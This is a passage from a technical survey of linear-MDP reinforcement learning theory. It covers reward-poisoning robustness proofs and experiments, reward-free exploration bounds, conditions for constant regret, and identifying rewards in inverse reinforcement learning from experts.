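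The larger penalty would ruin step 2, because it grows as fast as the data. In the two-step example it would be 1,728t, while the largest eigenvalue of Σ_2 is about 0.65, so the regression would retain less than 0.04% of the true visible component. No other penalty can solve the problem, because the learner's weights cannot be both accurate on the path and as short as 1/(2S). Features have length at most 1, so weights of that length cannot represent a Q-value above 1/(2S). This limit is 1/6 in the example, but the policy's action at x has a Q-value of 0.85.

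The proof also has a second way to enforce the length limit. It multiplies the hidden component by a number α_h between 0 and 1, chosen to bring the new parameter within √d:

θ_h′ = θ_h^∥ + α_h θ̂_h^⊥,

where θ̂_h is the parameter recovered from the learner's weights. Such an α_h always exists, and the rewards on the path do not change. But the rewards of the alternatives do, and the proof does not check the margin again.

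The margin can change sign. In the two-step example, if b has features (0, 0.8, 0.2) at u and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) at v, its true rewards are 0.76 and 0.64. If an attacker replaces the hidden third coordinate of θ_2 with −2.5, these rewards fall to 0.14 and 0.02. The target's actions earn 0.2 and 0.5, so π beats b by at least 0.06 in both states. However, the false parameter (0.2, 0.8, −2.5) has length 2.63, above the limit of 1.73. Shrinking its hidden component to −1.52 satisfies the limit but raises the reward of b at u to 0.34, more than the target's 0.2. The program therefore gives ε* ≈ −0.14 and classifies the process as robust.

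The attack with −2.5 would nevertheless succeed against ordinary LSVI-UCB. Every reward the learner could encounter lies between 0 and 1. The regret proof of Jin and colleagues uses the length limit on θ_h only to show that value weights are no longer than 2H√d, about 6.9 here, and the false process satisfies that bound. The theorem might still hold if its example were a different learner, such as one that rejects any reward parameter longer than √d, but this would need a new proof.

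Wang and colleagues avoid rescaling in the one-step case by choosing the penalty so that the learner's whole estimate is shorter than a constant slightly below 1. Replacing the visible component with the true one then changes the estimate by a vanishing amount, so it stays within the limit and its hidden component doesn't have to shrink. This is easier in a bandit because the learner estimates the reward parameter itself, whereas LSVI-UCB estimates value weights, which also include later rewards.

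Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count the boundary case ε* = 0 as robust, but their argument considers only attacks that leave the rewards on the path unchanged. If θ_2 in the original example were (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), actions a and b would tie at v, and ε* would be 0. An attacker could then add a small δ to the reward of a at u, which would lower the predicted reward of b at v to 2 × 0.5 − (0.5 + δ) = 0.5 − δ. If the attacker also supplied a reward of 0.5 − δ when the learner tried b at v, and 0 when it tried b at u, π would have a margin of δ.

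This adds a cost of δ/2 per episode on the path. If the learner's regret is at most of order √T in every process, it deviates in at most order √T/δ episodes. With δ = T^{−1/4}, the cost on the path and the number of deviations are both at most of order T^{3/4}. The total cost is sublinear, so the process is attackable in this way even though ε* is 0.

None of these problems affects the original example with π as the target. Action b at v is better than a by 0.3, and b's features lie inside the visited span, so the hidden component does not affect the comparison. If LSVI-UCB with its usual penalty of 1 followed π in nearly all episodes, it would estimate that gap accurately and switch to b. The evidence for robustness is therefore strongest when an alternative inside the visited span is clearly better than the target's action.

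### Experiments with learned features

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on Half-Cheetah, Mountain-Car and Pendulum, using the linear features learned by CTRL. The attacker wanted the cheetah robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. They trained these target policies in copies of the tasks with altered rewards.

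CTRL's features vary from run to run, so the experimenters could collect, for each task, 100 learned environments that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. They ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes and applied two tests to each attack. The cost test fitted a straight line to the cumulative cost early in the run and checked whether later costs tended to fall below it. The behaviour test checked whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted, such as moving at a negative average speed in Half-Cheetah. The table gives the percentage of environments in which each test's result matched the program's classification.

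| Task | Vulnerable, cost test | Vulnerable, behaviour test | Robust, cost test | Robust, behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of the environments classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95% of those classed as robust. In the behaviour test, the attacker reached the goal in 7 to 12% of the robust environments. These successes are consistent with the theorem, which rules out only attacks that need little tampering.

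The cost test is weaker evidence of sublinear growth. An attack with a cost of 1 per episode at first and 0.9 per episode afterward would pass the test because its total cost would fall below the fitted line, but that total would still grow linearly with the number of episodes.

The results also don't show whether Half-Cheetah is vulnerable. The same task produced both vulnerable and robust environments, so the classification describes the learned features together with the target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original, often non-linear environment, although they conclude that the test accurately predicts attack success there. A robot's designer could not rely on a single classification as robust, because another run of CTRL might reverse it.

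Feature quality could explain part of the difference between the classes. The experimenters stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand to get enough environments in each class. With poor features, a learner might fail to adopt the target policy even if the attacker could change every reward without limit. Training the same learner directly on the target's rewards would show how often this happens.

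Learned features also make the exact program fragile. A policy in a continuous task visits many states, and the features a neural network assigns to them will usually span all d dimensions, if only barely. The condition on the path's rewards then forces θ_h† = θ_h, so the attacker has no hidden component to change, and only a policy that was already best could have a positive margin. In practice, the classification may therefore depend on how many states the analyst samples and how the solver handles nearly hidden directions.

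A separate experiment measured this sensitivity on synthetic linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the reward parameters left the sign of ε* unchanged in at least 98% of processes where ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1. For processes with ε* closer to zero, this share fell to 60%. Noise in the transitions never changed the sign, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels.

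## What does it take to recover the missing directions?

In the two-step example, a is the action π takes in each state and b is the other action. The trajectories of π leave undetermined two rewards that some policy could collect, those for taking b at x and at u. The simplest remedy is to add a second policy that takes b at x and u, and a at v. This policy visits the feature vector (0, 0, 1) at both steps. Together with the features π visits, this vector covers both reachable dimensions at step 1 and all three at step 2.

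Suppose half of the episodes follow each policy. The learner then sees b at x in half of the episodes and b at u in a quarter. If the reward noise has standard deviation 0.5, estimating the reward with a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 episodes for b at x and 400 for b at u. A single policy that chose at random between a and b at x and u would do equally well.

The untried actions are easy to find here. In a larger process, reaching a missing direction may require a long sequence of particular actions, and a learner that doesn't know the transitions has to discover that sequence first.

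### Exploring without a reward

Reward-free exploration is the problem of collecting trajectories that can be used to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, define it in two phases. The learner first chooses how many episodes, K, to run and records states and actions but no rewards. It must then be able to produce a policy whose value is within ε of the best for any admissible reward function. With high probability, the same trajectories must work for all these reward functions at once.

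A learner whose rewards are unknown but observable can use the same method and record the rewards as it goes. Trajectories that make the confidence width small everywhere serve both purposes.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an early algorithm for linear MDPs that combines the LSVI-UCB framework with an artificial reward for visiting poorly sampled features. The algorithm needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced this to d²H⁵/ε², up to logarithmic factors and a term that grows only as 1/ε.

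Their method uses fewer episodes on directions that are harder to reach. At each step h, it divides the feature vectors into sets numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that no policy visits set i with probability above 2^{−i+1}. It then collects data until the confidence width of every vector in set i is below a tolerance proportional to 2^i ε. The tolerance doubles from one set to the next while the maximum visiting probability halves, so each set contributes about equally to the final error. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, so set i needs samples in proportion to 1/(4^i ε²). Each sample takes about 2^i episodes to obtain, so the number of episodes needed halves from one set to the next.

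The guarantee covers policies' returns, so it does not ensure an accurate estimate of every reachable reward coefficient. If the best policy for reaching some direction succeeds once in a million episodes, the algorithm can ignore that direction unless ε is tiny. An analyst who wants the coefficient itself has to run enough episodes to reach that direction. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that their procedure can also collect the data this analyst needs, with a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance.

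In a tabular process, a learner needs more samples if it doesn't know the reward in advance. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that an algorithm that must handle every reward function needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Existing algorithms attain this rate. If the reward will come from a class of polynomial size, the leading term falls to SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of S arises because a learner that knows nothing about the reward has to learn all transitions well, including those that turn out not to matter.

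In linear MDPs, exploring without rewards takes no more episodes than learning with them, at least in how the number scales with d. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that some linear MDPs require on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes even when the learner sees the rewards from the start. Tabular MDPs are not among these hard cases, because with d = SA and observed rewards they need a number of samples proportional to d. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of H³.

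Until then, no comparable lower bound existed for linear MDPs. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) points out that the lower bound in the 2020 paper covers a much larger class, in which only the optimal Q-function has to be linear, and so gives little information about linear MDPs.

Changing the policy after every episode can be impractical. A clinic, for example, might revise its treatment rule only twice a year. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) studies how to explore with few changes of policy. It assumes that all d feature directions can be covered at every step, as measured by an eigenvalue λ* > 0. The two-step example violates this assumption at step 1, where no policy reaches the direction (1, −1, 0). Dropping the unreachable coordinate would make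 the assumption hold, but that requires knowing which directions are unreachable.

### When can a learner stop exploring?

A learner whose only goal is high return should eventually stop trying inferior actions, if it can do so safely. Whether it can depends on the UniSOFT condition of Papini and colleagues, which requires the optimal policy's features to span all reachable feature directions at every step.

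Without the condition, as mentioned earlier, no algorithm can combine constant regret in one process with sublinear regret under all other reward parameters. The proof of this result, Theorem 5 of Papini and colleagues, starts from a lower limit on exploration. Take a suboptimal policy π′ whose return is Δ below the optimum, and let D be the difference between the average feature vectors of π′ and the optimal policy at step h. Let Λ_K be the sum of φφᵀ over the feature vectors that the learner meets at step h in K episodes. If the algorithm's regret grows no faster than K^α in every process of the class, for some α below 1, then for large K

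log K · Dᵀ E[Λ_K]⁻¹ D ≤ Δ² / (2(1 − α)).

The left side contains the squared uncertainty about how much step h contributes to the difference between the two policies. The inequality therefore requires this squared uncertainty to shrink at least as fast as 1/log K.

The inequality comes from comparing the true parameter θ_h with a false one, θ_h + v, under which π′ would be as good as the optimal policy, so that D·v = Δ. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the expected evidence against the false parameter, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, is ½vᵀE[Λ_K]v. A learner with sublinear regret must behave differently under the two parameters, except with a probability of about K^{α−1}, and this requires evidence of about (1 − α) log K. Among all v with D·v = Δ, the hardest to detect gives evidence of Δ²/(2DᵀE[Λ_K]⁻¹D). Requiring this to be at least (1 − α) log K and rearranging gives the inequality.

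Suppose the regret were constant. The learner would take suboptimal actions only a finite number of times on average, so Λ_K would stop growing outside the optimal policy's visited span. If UniSOFT fails, some suboptimal policy has a D that lies partly outside this span. The term DᵀE[Λ_K]⁻¹D then stays above a positive constant, so its product with log K grows without limit, which contradicts the inequality.

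The two-step example shows how much exploration this requires. Its optimal policy takes a at x, and replacing that action by b lowers the expected return by 0.4. For this change, DᵀE[Λ_K]⁻¹D is about 1/N, where N is the expected number of times the learner has tried b at x. With α = ½, the inequality requires N to be at least 6.25 log K, so the total loss from trying b must keep growing with log K. It is still small after a million episodes, when the requirement is about 86 tries and the loss is about 35.

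The theorem allows the reward parameter to take any value, so known limits on rewards can weaken its conclusion. If rewards could not exceed 1 and action a in state x earned 1, the learner would have no reason to try b there, since both actions lead to the same next states.

### How fast exploration ends under UniSOFT

Papini and colleagues also prove that UniSOFT is sufficient for constant regret in linear MDPs with a unique optimal policy. Let λ₊ be the smallest positive eigenvalue of the optimal policy's feature covariance at any step, and let Δ now be the smallest positive gap between the value of the best action and that of another action in the same state. With high probability, LSVI-UCB makes its last mistake no later than an episode of order

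max( d³H⁴/λ₊², d²H⁴/(Δ²λ₊³) ),

up to logarithmic factors. Its total regret is of order d³H⁵/Δ times the logarithm of that episode number.

The argument begins with a regret bound of order √k that holds without UniSOFT. Every mistake adds at least Δ to the regret, so the learner makes at most on the order of √k/Δ mistakes in the first k episodes. In all other episodes, it follows the optimal policy and adds data along every reachable direction. The covariance therefore grows almost in proportion to k, and the confidence width of every reachable state-action pair shrinks as 1/√k. Once the sum of the widths over the remaining steps, multiplied by the bonus factor, is small compared with Δ, the learner cannot choose a wrong action again.

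The condition depends on the features as well as the process. Papini and colleagues illustrate this with a process that has two states, two actions and two steps. Originally, the features of the optimal actions span both dimensions at each step. They then replace these features at the last step with two parallel vectors, one ⅝ times the other. The reward parameter and all rewards stay the same, but the features of the optimal actions now span only one of the two dimensions at that step, and LSVI-UCB can no longer have constant regret.

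In simulations of 30,000 episodes, averaged over 100 runs, the regret of LSVI-UCB levelled off with the original features and kept growing with the altered ones. The theoretical limit on when the last mistake occurs is very loose here. The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.02 and the smallest gap is about 0.09, so the formula gives roughly a billion episodes even without its constants and logarithms. The simulations used a smaller exploration bonus than the theory prescribes.

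An analyst who has several valid feature maps doesn't need to know which one satisfies UniSOFT. LSVI-LEADER, another algorithm by Papini and colleagues, computes an optimistic value under each map and uses the lowest, which is still optimistic because all the values are upper bounds with high probability. In one test with three maps, none satisfied the condition at both steps, but one did at step 1 and another at step 2. The regret still levelled off. However, using N maps increases the worst-case regret bound by a factor of √N.

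Papini and colleagues also tested features learned by neural networks. They trained policies on eight standard control tasks with A2C, a common deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and checked whether the last-layer features along the policy's trajectories spanned all dimensions. With 16 features, this held in two tasks, and with 32 features, in four. The smallest eigenvalues ranged from 0.02 down to 0.0001. At 0.0001, the factor 1/λ₊³ is a trillion, so the guarantee has no practical value. On CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole, the policy got a perfect score with features that spanned a single dimension, so good performance doesn't show that a policy's data cover many directions.

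### Constant regret without UniSOFT

*Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, whose regret is of order d³H⁵/Δ, up to logarithmic factors that don't depend on the number of episodes. The algorithm does not need UniSOFT, and it tolerates rewards and transitions that are only approximately linear, as long as the error is below about Δ/(√d·H²).

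This is consistent with Theorem 5 because the two results measure regret differently. The theorem concerns average regret, whereas the bound of Zhang and colleagues holds with probability 1 − δ for a fixed δ. When the bound fails, the learner may settle on the wrong policy and lose a fixed amount in every later episode.

In the two-step example, suppose the learner already knows the reward of a at x and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. After about nine tries of b, it has a 99% chance of correctly concluding that b is worse. If it then stops exploring, its regret is constant in 99% of cases and may grow linearly in the rest. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million takes about 36 tries. To keep the average regret small over K episodes, the chance of error has to shrink as K grows. Zhang and colleagues set that chance to δ = 1/K², which brings back the factor of log K.

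### Adding an expert's actions to the recorded rewards

A learner who cannot try the missing actions may be able to watch someone else take them. The choices of the earlier softmax expert, with λ = 0.2, reveal only differences in reward between actions: b earns 0.4 less than a at x, 0.4 more at u and 0.3 more at v. The rewards recorded along the trajectories of π show that a earns 0.5 at x and 0.2 at u, so b earns 0.1 at x and 0.6 at u. Together, the two data sets determine the reward in every reachable direction, although neither does so alone.

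The learner doesn't even need to know λ in advance. Under the linear model, the recorded rewards imply that b is better than a at v by 0.3. The expert's log-odds for b at v are 1.5, so λ must be 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. The learner can then use λ to convert the log-odds at u and x into rewards. This works only if the expert is equally consistent in all three states. If it were more consistent at u than at v, the inferred reward of b at u would be too high.

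### Two experts with the same reward

If no rewards are recorded and the analyst observes only one softmax expert in a tabular process, potential shaping leaves the value of each state undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that a second expert can resolve this ambiguity, but the two experts must have the same reward function and differ in their discount factors or environments.

This is because the same reward must explain both policies. With endless episodes, the earlier formula expresses this reward in terms of either expert's policy, value function, discount factor and transitions. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward and leaves SA linear equations, one for each state-action pair, in the 2S unknown state values. If these equations determine either expert's value function up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

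*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a rank test. Let T_a and T̃_a be the two experts' transition matrices under action a, and let γ and γ̃ be their discount factors. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix with block rows (I − γT_a, I − γ̃T̃_a), one for each action a, has rank 2S − 1. The rank cannot reach 2S, because adding a constant to every reward never changes either policy.

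If only the discount factors differ, the test is simpler. Subtracting T_a for each other action from T_a for one fixed action and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank S − 1, so the agent's choices must affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways.

Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, A and B. If all rewards are zero, a softmax expert chooses A and B equally often. Now let the rewards be 0 for staying in A, −0.9 for moving from A to B, 0.1 for staying in B and 1 for moving from B to A. An expert with discount factor 0.9 still chooses both equally often, because these rewards are pure potential shaping for that discount factor. An expert with discount factor 0.5 gives less weight to the later benefits of being in B, so the same rewards amount to a penalty of 0.4 for choosing B. With λ = 0.2, this expert chooses A 88% of the time. Observing both experts therefore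 distinguishes the two reward functions.

If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the penalty would be only 0.01 and the expert would choose A 51.25% of the time. We would need about 6,400 choices for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the system of equations must be well conditioned as well as solvable. Rolland and colleagues add that errors in the estimated transitions can change the rank, and give a separate test for this case.

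In a tabular version of the two-step example, with a separate reward for each state-action pair, a second discount factor would not help. Both actions at x lead to the same distribution over next states, so the choice at x contains no information about the values of u and v. A second environment could provide that information. Suppose another softmax expert with λ = 0.2 faces the same rewards in a copy of the process where b at x always leads to u. This expert takes a at x 93% of the time, compared with 88% in the original. The difference in log-odds between the two environments, multiplied by λ, is about 0.107. This is half the difference between the values of v and u, with v higher, because a leads to v half of the time. With the original three features, one expert was enough to recover this difference because of linearity.

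Rolland and colleagues extend the test to rewards that are linear in d known, linearly independent features. The unknowns are the two value functions and the d reward coefficients, and each state-action pair gives one equation per expert. If the features can represent a constant reward, as they always can in a linear MDP, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this larger system has rank 2S + d − 1. Fewer features make the condition easier to satisfy, as long as they can still represent the true reward.

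Some rewards cannot be recovered no matter how many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tabular processes in which part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If the reward includes a bonus for every rainy day, the bonus changes no expert's behaviour, because no expert can affect how often it rains. For the same reason, an analyst who only wants to choose a policy can ignore the bonus.

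### Assuming that rewards are simple

Without another data source, the analyst can add assumptions about the reward, such as that it stays the same over time. Cao and colleagues give a case in which this assumption lets the analyst recover the reward, up to a constant, from a single softmax expert. In their case, the process is deterministic, and the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every other state within D moves. The horizon is D + 1 steps, and the reward at the end of the episode is known.

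Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a looser assumption, that the reward changes only rarely. They look for the reward function with the fewest changes among all those that explain a softmax expert's policy. A greedy method solves this problem exactly in polynomial time, although such problems are often computationally hard. It works backward from the last step and extends each interval as long as one constant reward can explain the policy on it.

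The greedy method is correct only if the choice of reward on a later interval cannot prevent a constant reward on an earlier one. The published proof of this changes the reward only at the last step of the earlier interval, so the reward is no longer constant on that interval. The claim still holds, because adding the same shaping term ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)|s,a] at every step of the earlier interval keeps the reward constant and can match any required value at the interval's end.

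Shehab and colleagues tested the method in a 5-by-5 grid world with 50 steps and a reward that changed five times. Given the exact policy, the method found all five changes at the right times. With estimated policies, it found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 from a million, and it took 8 million to recover all five in every run. When data are scarce, more reward functions fit, and the method picks one that is simpler than the true one.

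They also assume that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features, so a matrix whose columns each hold the rewards at one step has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, a standard convex substitute. In a grid world where the expert alternately sought home and water, this recovered both features. The inferred rewards also predicted behaviour well in two modified grids. When walls blocked some moves, the expert's trajectories had an average log-likelihood of −1.252 under the inferred rewards, close to the −1.250 under the true ones. Two older methods scored −1.355 and −1.324, both worse than reusing the policy from the original grid (−1.285).

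These assumptions select one reward from the set that fits the data, without changing that set. The recovered features were accurate because the true reward had the assumed structure. When the true reward lacks that structure, the data may not reveal the mistake. In the two-step example, no number of trajectories of π would contradict the false assumption that θ_1 = θ_2.

### Choosing for the worst case

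If some directions stay hidden, most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose choosing the output that minimizes the worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the data. They call this minimum the uninformativeness of the data for the task.

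If m and M are the smallest and largest differences between two policies' returns that fit the data, the robust estimate of the difference is (m + M)/2 and the uninformativeness is (M − m)/2. In the two-step example, switching from a to b at x could change the return by anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The robust estimate is therefore 0, with an error of at most 0.5, and the true change is −0.4. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits the data could be off by as much as 1. For a switch at v, the uninformativeness is zero because the same data determine the change exactly.

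In an example by Lazzati and Metelli, a simulated person values three kinds of objects along a road, and the analyst has six pieces of evidence about these values, such as demonstrations and comparisons. The person prefers one driving policy to another by 0.39, but the evidence is consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. That is half the largest error possible if the analyst chose an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence. But the range includes both positive and negative values, so the analyst can't tell which policy the person prefers.

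If the task is to output a reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the data. For example, if only the rewards 0 and 1 fit, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5.

The worst case can guide the choice of policy in two ways. The pessimistic learner described earlier maximises the lowest possible return, so it keeps a at u. Lazzati and Metelli measure loss by regret, the shortfall against the best policy for the same reward. At u, keeping a could give a regret of up to 0.8, if b earns 1, while switching to b could give at most 0.2, if b earns 0. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours b, which is in fact the better action.

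### Averaging over the rewards that fit

The worst case may be very unlikely, so another approach is to average over the rewards that fit. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over these rewards equals its return under their mean. The analyst therefore only needs to compute the mean reward and find the best policy for it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses this fact to predict how an expert would behave in a new environment, where rewards that explain the same demonstrations can imply different behaviour.

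The result depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before the analyst has seen any data. Suppose an agent can either stop, which ends the episode, or go on and then choose between two further actions. If all four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, going on is optimal with a probability of about 64%, because the agent can take the better of the two later rewards. Lazzati and Metelli construct alternative weightings that make all the policies an expert could demonstrate equally likely, and derive formulas for the resulting mean rewards. These weightings are neutral about the expert's policy in the original environment, but can still favour some policies in a new one.

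The next table applies several rules to the two-step example. All of them use the rewards that π collected, known transitions and the limits of 0 and 1. The average gives equal weight to all possible rewards of b at x and u.

| Rule | Action at x | Action at u | Action at v | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the hidden component to zero | a | a | b | 1.0 |
| Maximise the lowest possible return | a | a | b | 1.0 |
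| Minimise the worst regret | a or b | b | b | 1.2 or 0.8 |
| Maximise the average return | a or b | b | b | 1.2 or 0.8 |
| Maximise the highest possible return | b | b | b | 0.8 |

The ties at x arise because a earns 0.5 there, halfway between the limits for b. If the learner may randomise, the rule that minimises the worst regret has no tie. It takes b half the time at x and 80% of the time at u, which reduces the worst regret from 0.6 to 0.33. Trying b 25 times in each of these two states would give estimates of both missing rewards with a standard error of 0.1, small enough to show with high confidence which action is better.
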